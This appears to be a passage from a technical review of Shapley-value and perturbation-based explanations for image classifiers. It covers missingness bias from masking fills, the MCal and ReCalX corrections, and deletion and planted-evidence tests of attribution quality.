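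With dropped tokens, the transformer's explanations agreed perfectly across fill colours, but only because the fill colour isn't used in the calculation. A better test is whether removing the top patches changes the prediction. On the ResNet-50, the network's own LIME explanation did no better than a random ranking, because removing almost any patches changed the prediction. The transformer's own explanation clearly did best on the transformer. After the ResNet-50 was retrained on masked images, its own explanation clearly did best on it too.

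### How much of the image Shapley sampling hides

Shapley estimators use more heavily masked images than LIME does. A removal cycle runs the model once at every level of masking, from no patches hidden to all of them. The table gives the share of evaluations beyond three levels, for an image with 196 patches:

| Sampling method | More than 25% hidden | More than 50% hidden | More than 75% hidden |
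|---|---|---|---|
| Removal cycle | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| KernelSHAP | 59% | 50% | 40% |
| Each patch hidden with probability 1/2 | Nearly 100% | 47% | Nearly 0% |

The last row is the usual choice for LIME, and almost all of its images are close to half hidden. In a removal cycle, three-quarters of the evaluations are past the point where the ResNet-50's predictions became mostly unrelated to the picture. KernelSHAP evaluates more images that are lightly masked, but also more that are almost entirely black. Paired sampling still produces heavily masked images, because the complement of a lightly masked image is heavily masked.

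Not all missingness bias distorts the ranking of regions. Suppose that the fill lowers the output by an amount h that depends only on how many regions are hidden, with h(0) = 0. By linearity, the new scores are the old ones plus the scores of a game that depends only on coalition size. All regions are interchangeable in that game, so they share its total equally:

$$\phi_i'=\phi_i+\frac{h(n)}{n}$$

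In the three-region example, suppose the bias lowers the output on the all-black image from 0.10 to 0.04. The scores change from 0.50, 0.30 and 0 to 0.52, 0.32 and 0.02. The order stays the same, but C now gets credit just for covering some of the black. Any bias that arises when one or two regions are hidden cancels out of the exact scores, but it still adds noise to each removal cycle.

Real bias is unlikely to be this simple. The crossword predictions suggest that the arrangement of the black squares matters as well as their number, and such an effect can raise some regions' scores and lower others.

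Bias can also waste many of the evaluations. Suppose the output for "cat" falls to almost zero whenever more than a quarter of the image is black. A patch's contribution is then informative only if the patch is among the last quarter to be restored. With 196 patches, 2,000 evaluations allow only ten cycles, so the chance that a given patch is never in the last quarter is 0.75^10, or 5.6%. About 11 patches would get a score of roughly zero because of where they fell in the ten orders.

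### Measuring the bias in medical images

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, fine-tuned a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on each of three medical datasets: brain scans, chest X-rays and microscope images of breast tissue. They then blacked out from 0 to 15/16 of the patches in steps of 1/16, which is nearly the whole range of masking that a removal cycle covers.

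In one example from Sridhar and colleagues, the model correctly labels a brain scan "tumor". It keeps that label when some of the relevant patches are hidden, but switches to "healthy" when irrelevant patches are hidden and the tumour is still visible. The shift towards "healthy" appeared across the dataset, even when the researchers avoided hiding the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be.

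Their measure of bias compares how often the model predicts each class on complete and on masked images. If $p_c$ is the share of complete images that the model assigns to class c, and $q_c$ is the share of masked images, the bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D=\sum_c q_c\,\ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

The divergence is zero if the shares are the same and grows as they differ more. With four equally common classes, a divergence of 0.118 corresponds roughly to one class growing from 25% to about 47% of predictions while the other three shrink.

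The measure has two weaknesses. It compares only class totals, so it would miss a model that swapped its "cat" and "dog" predictions on masked images if both classes were equally common. It can also be large for an unbiased model. If "healthy" is the most common class, at 30% of scans, it is the best prediction for a completely hidden scan, but a model that always predicted it for such scans would have a divergence of 1.20. Comparing average probabilities instead of predicted labels would avoid this second problem, because an ideal model's probabilities still average to the true class frequencies.

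Information loss probably explains little of the measured divergence on the brain scans. A model retrained on masked scans receives no more information about the hidden patches than the original model, yet its divergence was more than 100 times lower.

### Correcting the outputs without changing the network

Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction called MCal, which leaves the network as it is and adjusts only its logits, the raw class scores. If z is the list of logits for a masked image, MCal replaces it with

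$$R(z)=Wz+b$$

where W is a square table of weights and b is a list of constants, one for each class. Suppose that a masked scan gives "healthy" a probability of 70% and "tumour" 30%. Lowering the "healthy" logit by 1.25 changes these to 40% and 60%.

The method fits W and b on pairs of complete and masked images, so that the corrected output on the masked image predicts the label the model gave the complete one. The fitting problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one. With four classes, the method fits only 20 numbers, and each fit took at most five seconds in the published tests. ImageNet's thousand classes would require about a million, so Sridhar and colleagues suggest a simpler form that adjusts each class separately. They also recommend fitting a different correction for each removal rate, because the bias changes with the amount hidden.

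The results in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* are divergences, so lower is better:

| Method | Brain scans | Chest X-rays | Breast tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patches, no correction | 0.118 | 0.170 | 0.187 |
| Mean fill | 0.151 | 0.097 | 0.420 |
| Attention masking | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.154 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.116 | 0.165 | 0.186 |
| Retraining on masked images | 0.00067 | 0.0267 | 0.0219 |
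| MCal | 0.00743 | 0.00882 | 0.00429 |

Only retraining and MCal reduced the bias substantially on all three datasets. Retraining was clearly better on the brain scans, and MCal was three to five times better on the other two. Mean fill, which replaces black with the average colour, helped on the X-rays but more than doubled the bias on breast tissue, so it is not a safe remedy.

The comparison between MCal and retraining is uneven because MCal used a separate correction for each removal rate, while retraining produced one network for all rates. Each patch in that network's training images was hidden with probability 1/2, so few images had more than three-quarters of their patches hidden. Sridhar and colleagues note that a single MCal correction for all rates usually did worse than retraining.

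They also found that MCal improved LIME and SHAP explanations of brain scans, as measured by sufficiency, the drop in the model's output when only the highest-ranked regions stay visible. This is weak evidence that the rankings themselves improved, because MCal moves the outputs on masked scans towards the original prediction, and that can reduce the drop for any ranking.

### Correcting confidence as well as class

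Even if the predicted class is right, its probability can be wrong, and Shapley values built from probabilities depend on these numbers. A model is calibrated if, among all predictions made with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, measured how far four ImageNet models depart from this when parts of the image are hidden. The table gives the calibration error at the worst level of masking, where zero is perfect. ReCalX is their correction:

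| Model | Zero fill | Zero fill with ReCalX | Blur | Blur with ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.013 | 0.416 | 0.014 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.010 | 0.071 | 0.009 |
| Vision transformer | 0.262 | 0.008 | 0.037 | 0.007 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.030 | 0.055 | 0.010 |

Blur was much less harmful than zeros for three of the models, but for ResNet50 the choice between them made no difference. ResNet50 also had its largest errors when little of the image was hidden, while for most of the other models the error tended to grow with the amount hidden.

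ReCalX divides all the logits by a number called the temperature. Temperatures above 1 make the model less confident, and temperatures below 1 make it more confident. ReCalX uses a different temperature for each of ten levels of masking. A single temperature fitted on complete images is not enough, and it raised the vision transformer's worst error from 0.262 to 0.306.

Temperature scaling changes the classifier's confidence but never the order of the classes, so if "maze" has the highest logit, it still does after ReCalX. This explains why temperature scaling had almost no effect on the class frequencies in the medical tests. The small differences from the uncorrected model are presumably noise.

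Unlike Jain and colleagues, Decker and colleagues also tested Shapley estimates. They ran KernelSHAP on 200 ImageNet images and measured how much the scores changed after tiny changes to the image. With zero fill, ReCalX reduced the average change in scores by 5% for ResNet50, 9% for the vision transformer, 15% for SigLIP and 23% for DenseNet121. These results link poor calibration to unstable Shapley estimates, although stable scores are not necessarily accurate.

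### Does dropping tokens avoid the bias?

The medical results conflict with the 2022 claim that dropping tokens avoids missingness bias. Attention masking prevents the visible tokens from using any information from the hidden ones. Covert and colleagues, who developed ViT Shapley, point out that its outputs are equivalent to those from dropping tokens when the network bases its prediction on its class token, a standard design. Yet in the medical tests, attention masking reduced the bias by only 12% on X-rays and 18% on breast tissue, and on brain scans it was worse than black patches.

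Covert and colleagues had already hidden random patches from vision transformers and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved from those for the complete image. Attention masking worked well when less than 25% of the patches were missing, but the predictions moved further from the originals as more were hidden. Fine-tuning on masked images largely corrected this, and after fine-tuning, filling patches with zeros worked about as well as attention masking.

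Dropping tokens removes the black squares but still gives the network an input unlike any in its training. A transformer trained only on inputs of 196 tokens may behave oddly when given 20.

The measure used may explain part of the disagreement. Jain and colleagues compared predicted labels, and a label can stay the same while its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.50, a change that Shapley values reflect. The data may matter too, since ImageNet photographs often contain large objects that remain recognisable from a few patches, while a tumour may occupy only one or two patches. Sridhar and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how the bias depends on the variety of the images and the design of the network.

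*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) still repeats the original claim that analysts can discard tokens without causing missingness bias. The evidence supports the weaker claim that dropping tokens greatly reduces the bias in ImageNet transformers, compared with blacking out regions for a ResNet-50, but does not reliably remove it in other models or at the high removal rates that Shapley sampling requires.

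### Is a corrected model still the model being explained?

Explanations of a retrained network may not hold for the original, which Jain and colleagues treat as an important reason to prefer dropping tokens.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, accept that fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour but find little sign of it. They fine-tuned models with one random patch replaced by zeros in half of the training images. Accuracy on complete images rose from 76.1% to 76.9% for a ResNet-50 and from 81.4% to 82.7% for a vision transformer. On images missing the patch that mattered most, the ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 41.9% to 54.0%. But similar accuracy is weak evidence that a network works the same way before and after fine-tuning. Training with one missing patch also does not prepare a network for the nearly empty images in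 a removal cycle.

Covert and colleagues handle this better by fine-tuning the copy to reproduce the original model's outputs. The copy is then a surrogate, like those in the previous section, used to estimate the original model's conditional average rather than to replace the model. They also train on all coalition sizes equally often, which matches a removal cycle. But the resulting scores are conditional Shapley values, so a background that the model ignores can still get credit, as in the boat example.

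Decker and colleagues argue that a correction is acceptable if it preserves the information in the model's outputs about the true class. Temperature scaling meets this criterion because anyone who knows the temperature can recover the original probabilities. MCal can also change the predicted class, because its weights can combine the logits of several classes. For example, if a slightly raised "tumour" logit on a mostly black scan is a good sign of a tumour, MCal can learn to predict "tumour" even though the original model would have predicted "healthy". The explanation then describes the model together with MCal's correction.

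If the model is left uncorrected, the scores accurately reflect how it responds to black squares. This is useful if the model will receive such images in practice, for example from a damaged camera sensor. But someone who wants to know why the model recognised a cat in an ordinary photograph may learn more about its response to black squares than about its response to the cat.

MCal and ReCalX both work on the logits, so an analyst doesn't have to decide in advance whether to apply the correction. The analyst can store the logits from one set of evaluations and compute the Shapley estimates with and without it. Once the correction has been fitted, this takes no further runs of the model. Both estimates use the same coalitions, so if a region's score changes sharply, its importance depends on how the model handles the fill.

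## Testing the explanations by deletion and against planted evidence

Explaining the same photograph with different fills or different numbers of model evaluations may produce different scores. The squared error from the benchmarks cannot be used to choose between fills, because it is calculated for a fixed fill. Most researchers therefore test finished explanations by deletion, which checks whether high-scoring regions matter to the model's output. A few instead plant the evidence in the image or the network, so they know the right answer in advance.

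### Removing regions in order of their scores

The deletion test, also called pixel flipping, starts from the complete image and removes regions in order of their scores, running the model after each removal. If it removes one region at a time, it is a removal cycle with a fixed order instead of a random one. For an order π, the result is the average output along the way, usually called the area under the curve:

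$$\text{area}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{s=0}^{n}v\bigl(N\setminus\{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_s\}\bigr)$$

The test can run in either direction. If the highest-scoring region goes first, a good explanation makes the output fall quickly, so a low area is better. If the lowest-scoring region goes first, the output should stay high for as long as possible, so a high area is better. In the three-region example under black fill, A, B and C scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0, which gives:

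| Order of removal | Complete image | One removed | Two removed | All removed | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first: A, B, C | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Least important first: C, B, A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Average of all six orders | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

Many papers report an insertion test, which starts from the fill and restores the highest-scoring region first. With the same fill, this test produces the same images as removing the lowest-scoring regions first, but in reverse order, so the two areas are equal.

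Exact Shapley values do not always score best on these tests. As *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* points out, a region can have a high average contribution and still be redundant once a similar region is visible. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a score of 0.10 on an empty image. Either ear adds 0.40, the second ear adds nothing, and the nose adds 0.15. The Shapley values are then 0.20 for each ear and 0.15 for the nose. Restoring both ears before the nose gives an insertion area of 0.44, while restoring one ear, then the nose, then the other ear gives 0.48. A noisy estimate that happened to rank the nose between the ears would therefore score higher than the exact values. The deletion test measures how useful a ranking is for one purpose, not how much sampling error it contains.

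### The test needs a fill too

The test removes a region by covering it with something, so its results can depend on the choice of fill, which is the problem it is supposed to detect. Region C in the example is a black object that the classifier uses. Suppose one explanation ranks the regions A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B. If the test removes the most important regions first and covers them with black, the area is 0.35 for the first explanation and 0.40 for the second. The second looks worse, even though it gives C more importance, because a test that fills with black can't reward an explanation for finding a black object. If the test uses grey, both areas are 0.375.

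Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much such choices affect the outcome. They built 40 versions of the test from two ResNet50 networks, four region counts (25, 100, 500 and 5,000) and five fills:

- the average colour of the dataset
- the matching part of a random training image
- a single colour drawn from the image itself
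- simple inpainting, which extends the surrounding pixels into the gap
- inpainting with a diffusion model, a type of image generator

They used each version to rank gradient-based explanation methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and a random explanation on 100 ImageNet photographs. LRP passes the output back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs. The 40 versions produced 17 different rankings when the most important regions went first and 23 when the least important went first. Even a comparison of three methods had no stable winner. Saliency in this table is the size of the gradient:

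| Fill and direction | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images, most important first | Integrated gradients | LRP | Saliency |
| Training images, least important first | LRP | Saliency | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model, most important first | LRP | Saliency | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model, least important first | Integrated gradients | LRP | Saliency |

Anyone promoting integrated gradients could pick a version in which it comes first, and a critic could pick one in which it comes last.

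Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, found similar instability when they compared 14 evaluation metrics on nine explanation methods, none based on Shapley values. They tested pixel flipping with black, white and two kinds of random fill, and the results from different fills sometimes had a rank correlation below 0.2. A version that removed square patches was much steadier, with correlations above 0.85. But on a ResNet-50, both versions ranked a map of random numbers highly, when a useful test should rank it last.

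### How much the model still recognises

A random map can do well if almost any removal destroys the prediction, since the order of removal then hardly matters. Blücher and colleagues check for this by removing regions at random and averaging the probability of the original class over all removal levels. They call this average the R-OMS ("reference out-of-model-scope") score. It equals the expected area for a random order, which is 0.47 in the three-region example. When the score was low, the random explanation consistently beat established methods in both directions.

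The fill affected this score more than any other choice. The score typically varied by 0.188 between fills, 0.074 between region counts, 0.055 between models and 0.037 between region shapes. Filling with the diffusion model gave the highest scores. Filling with pieces of training images gave low ones, probably because the input then contained parts of two different scenes. On a vision transformer, filling with the diffusion model had nearly the same effect on the output and internal activations as dropping tokens.

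The effect of the fill also depends on the number of regions and on the network. Simple fills kept the prediction more stable with a few large regions, while inpainting did better with many small ones, since small gaps are easier to fill convincingly. The two ResNet50s have the same architecture but responded very differently to the average-colour fill. One had been trained with a more elaborate procedure on heavily altered images, and it still recognised objects when most of the picture was a flat colour. A fill that looks unnatural to a person may therefore have little effect on a particular network's predictions.

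A high R-OMS score doesn't prove that a fill has removed a region's information. If an inpainter is given an image of half a dog and draws the other half, the model will keep predicting "dog". The outline of a removed region can also reveal what was there, which may be why simple fills scored higher when the regions followed the borders of objects.

### Combining the two directions

The R-OMS score also limits how far an explanation can change the area in each direction of the test. With a score of 0.10, even a perfect explanation can lower the area by only 0.10 when the most important regions are removed first, but it can raise the area by up to 0.90 when the least important are removed first. With a score of 0.90, the limits are reversed. Across the 40 versions, the typical gap between methods rose with the R-OMS score when the most important regions were removed first (a correlation of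 0.88) and fell when the least important were removed first (−0.92).

Blücher and colleagues therefore subtract the area obtained by deleting the most important regions first from the area obtained by deleting the least important first, and call the difference the symmetric relevance gain. It is 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25 in the example and averages zero for a random explanation under any fill. It produced 7 different rankings, compared with 17 and 23 for the one-sided measures, and the remaining disagreements involved only neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score across the 40 versions was 0.0005, compared with 0.011 and 0.013 for the one-sided measures.

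The agreement makes it harder to pick a test that gives a convenient result, but it does not show that the agreed ranking is correct. The 40-version comparison that found this agreement covered gradient methods and LRP but not Shapley values.

### Shapley values and matched fills

The final comparison included Shapley values and used the standard ResNet50 with 25 regions. The first column of results below shows the symmetric relevance gain, tested with simple inpainting. The second shows the improvement over a random order when the most important regions are removed first, tested with the diffusion model. Higher is better in both.

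| Explanation | Both directions, simple inpainting | Most important first, diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, simple inpainting | 0.47 | – |
| Shapley values, training images | – | 0.22 |
| Shapley values, average colour | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| LRP | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Removing one region at a time | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Showing one region at a time | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 | 0.10 |

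The two methods that remove or show a single region filled the removed areas with simple inpainting in the first test and with training images in the second. These methods are the two extremes that a removal cycle averages over, and the average over all coalitions did better than either method in both tests. But LRP, which needs only one backward pass through the network, narrowly beat Shapley values with average-colour fill in the one-sided test.

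The difference between 0.47 and 0.40 looks like an argument for inpainting. However, the explanation that scored 0.47 used the same fill as the test. Blücher and colleagues also computed Shapley values with four fills and tested each set with all four. The table shows how far each explanation fell short, in symmetric relevance gain, of the one whose fill matched the test:

| Fill in the explanation | Tested with average colour | Tested with training images | Tested with one colour from the image | Tested with simple inpainting |
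|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0 | 0.065 | 0.007 | 0.070 |
| Training images | 0.001 | 0 | −0.002 | 0.048 |
| One colour from the image | 0.011 | 0.061 | 0 | 0.062 |
| Simple inpainting | 0.044 | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0 |

The explanation computed with the same fill as the test came first in every column but one, where it lost by 0.002. Inpainting beat the average colour by 0.070 when the test used inpainting, and lost to it by 0.044 when the test used the average colour. This makes sense, because an explanation describes how the model responds to the fill it was computed with, and a test with the same fill measures that same response. The results therefore cannot show which fill is better in general, but they suggest that training images are a fairly safe choice when the test's fill is unknown, since the explanation computed with them lost little except when the test used inpainting.

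Blücher and colleagues find it reassuring that even mismatched Shapley values beat LRP in the symmetric test. They limited the comparison to 25 regions so that the Shapley estimates would converge fully, so they did not test estimates made with a limited number of evaluations. With 25 regions, 2,000 evaluations are enough for 83 removal cycles, but with 196 patches they are enough for only ten, and sampling noise might cancel an advantage of 0.05 over LRP.

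Recent papers have started to report deletion results with more than one fill. *MambaLIFT* (2026) runs its deletion test with the average colour and then with blur, because the results depend on the fill. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) deletes pixels from least to most relevant with an average-colour fill, then uses both that order and the reverse with noisy values interpolated from neighbouring pixels. These repeats test whether one set of scores does well under several fills, but they do not show how the scores would change if they were computed with a different fill.

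### What experiments with different budgets show

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, provide the most useful evidence on small budgets. They started from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image behind soft-edged masks and scores each region by the average output when it is visible. By combining different options for each component, they built more than 300 methods and tested them on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three convolutional networks. Each image had about 49 regions. The results are symmetric relevance gains in percent, averaged over networks and types of region:

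| Evaluations | SHAP, random coalitions | SHAP, extreme coalitions first | RISE, random coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.8 | 13.3 | 16.0 |
| 400 | 22.3 | 17.3 | 22.9 |
| 4,000 or 8,000 | 24.0 | 18.8 | 25.6 |

With 50 random evaluations, the regression behind SHAP has about as many unknowns as data points, and its scores were much worse than those from simple averages. With the same number of evaluations, hiding one region at a time reached 13.3 and showing one at a time reached 14.9. This agrees with the earlier calculation that a biased method can beat an unbiased one when there are very few evaluations. Most of the benefit of more sampling came by 400 evaluations, or about eight per region.

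The middle column approximates KernelSHAP's usual emphasis on nearly complete and nearly empty images. It uses every coalition with exactly one region hidden or exactly one visible, then those with two, then three. With 49 regions, even 8,000 evaluations don't go beyond three, so the estimator uses no half-hidden images. Its low scores resemble the bias of shortened removal cycles. The test may exaggerate the problem because it hides the image in ten even steps, most of which fall in the range the estimator did not sample.

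These SHAP scores are an imperfect measure of Shapley sampling because the regression does not constrain their sum and multiplies each equation by the KernelSHAP weight instead of its square root. The scores therefore may not converge to the exact Shapley values, even with more evaluations.

The shape of the regions mattered more than the formula for the scores. For SHAP, replacing a square grid with SLIC superpixels raised the average result from 14.6 to 17.5. Keeping the grid but blending the scores across region borders raised it to 16.7. On the plain grid, SHAP, LIME and RISE all averaged between 14.6 and 15.8.

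Pihlgren and Främling never varied the fill. They used the average colour of ImageNet for every explanation and the average colour of the image being tested for every test.

Other experiments with sampled Shapley values also keep to one fill:

- Prabhakaran and colleagues used a single KernelSHAP budget of 1,024 coalitions in their main comparison. For their own method, they used mid-grey in both the explanations and the tests.
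- Mitchell and colleagues compared ways of choosing the orders for permutation sampling on a ResNet50, repeating each 25 times with different random seeds. Hidden tiles were always black.
- *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (2024) used a 1,000-sample permutation estimator with black fill on patches of 4 by 4 pixels. Five repeats differed by only about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per patch, so sampling noise was negligible, but the deletion test used black as well.

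*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) compared LRP with Captum's Shapley Value Sampling, the standard implementation of removal cycles. The test removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ImageNet photographs, most important first, and filled the gaps by simple inpainting. On one VGG16 network, Shapley sampling had an area of 5.54 and LRP 5.97, where lower is better. On another, LRP had the lower area, 4.98 against 5.20. Neither gap is large compared with the error bars of 0.16 to 0.25, and the Shapley figures come from only ten images per class because the method took so much computation.

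*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) divided small colour photographs into 64 squares and computed each square's Shapley value with two fills for removed squares, zeros and a learned fill. The zero-fill scores were mostly on the background, and the learned-fill scores were mostly on the objects. This does not make the learned-fill scores more accurate, because a classifier may rely on the background.

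No published experiment appears to vary the evaluation budget and the fill together for Shapley values of images, or to compare black with other fills while limiting Shapley Value Sampling to a few removal cycles. The nearest substitute is a comparison of separate studies that used the symmetric relevance gain. For Pihlgren and Främling's SHAP estimator, raising the number of random evaluations from 50 to 400 added 15.5 percentage points, and raising it to 4,000 or more added another 1.7. For the converged Shapley values of Blücher and colleagues, replacing the average colour with a fill that matched the test added 7 points.

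This suggests that sampling error is the larger problem at one evaluation per region, and that the fill may matter more at about eight or more. The comparison is rough because the studies differ in their networks, regions, estimators and test fills. The two effects also may not add up, since changing the fill can also affect how many cycles the scores need.

### Comparing explanations with a known answer

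A deletion test would be easier to trust if its ranking of methods agreed with an independent one. Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024), in *IBO*, compared the two using microscope images from cancer pathology in which experts had outlined the tumours. They ranked seven explanation methods, none based on Shapley values, by how well their heatmaps overlapped with the outlines. They then ran deletion tests on 100 tumour images, filling the deleted regions with a diffusion model trained only on healthy tissue. The deletion ranking matched the overlap ranking for five of the seven methods. The best of five simpler fills, which included black, blur and average colour, matched the overlap ranking for three.

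Healthy tissue is a sensible replacement here because the comparison then has a clear meaning. It explains why the model predicts a tumour rather than normal tissue. The evidence for the better ranking is weaker than it looks, because five of the seven methods had overlaps between 0.644 and 0.648 and their "correct" order could easily change with another sample. An expert's outline also shows where the tumour is, not which pixels the network uses.

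Training a network on artificial images does not fully solve this problem. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to tell apart two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly, but when shown the objects separately, it was always right about the edge objects and no better than chance on the central ones. A test that counted the central objects as evidence would have marked an accurate explanation as wrong.

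Zhang and colleagues therefore set a network's weights by hand. Their images contain four patches of differently coloured pixels on a very dark background, with red, green and blue all at 20 out of 255. The network counts the pixels of each colour and predicts the most common one. Pixels of the winning colour support the prediction, pixels of the other three weigh against it, and the background has no effect. To imitate how trained networks respond to unfamiliar input, Zhang and colleagues added channels that disturb the counts whenever an unexpected colour appears, including black, which a person could hardly tell from the background.

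A method passed the test if its explanation matched the planted evidence with an F1 score of at least 0.5. Occlusion and integrated gradients passed when the fill was the true background colour and failed when it was the wrong colour. LIME's result depended on how it divided the image into regions, and it failed with one of three segmentation methods. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values that works backwards through the network, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.

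The same network shows a weakness in deletion tests. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight methods by how well they matched the planted evidence, then ranked them again by insertion and deletion with black fill. The rank correlation with the planted-evidence ranking was 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion. Without the channels that react to unexpected colours, the correlations rose to 0.42 and 0.61. Integrated gradients came first in both black-fill tests but seventh of eight against the planted evidence. Its default version also starts from black, which may have helped it in the black-fill tests.

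*AttributionLab* does not test Shapley sampling, but the outcome is fairly easy to predict from the network's design. If the output is the network's raw count of orange pixels and the fill is the true background, each orange pixel adds exactly 1 whenever it appears, and every other pixel adds nothing. These contributions are the same in every order, so a single removal cycle would return the exact Shapley values, which would match the planted evidence. With black fill, every hidden pixel can disturb the count, including those in the background. Restoring a background pixel would then change the output, so the pixel would receive credit even though the network ignores it in the original image. More removal cycles would make the estimate of this false credit more precise.
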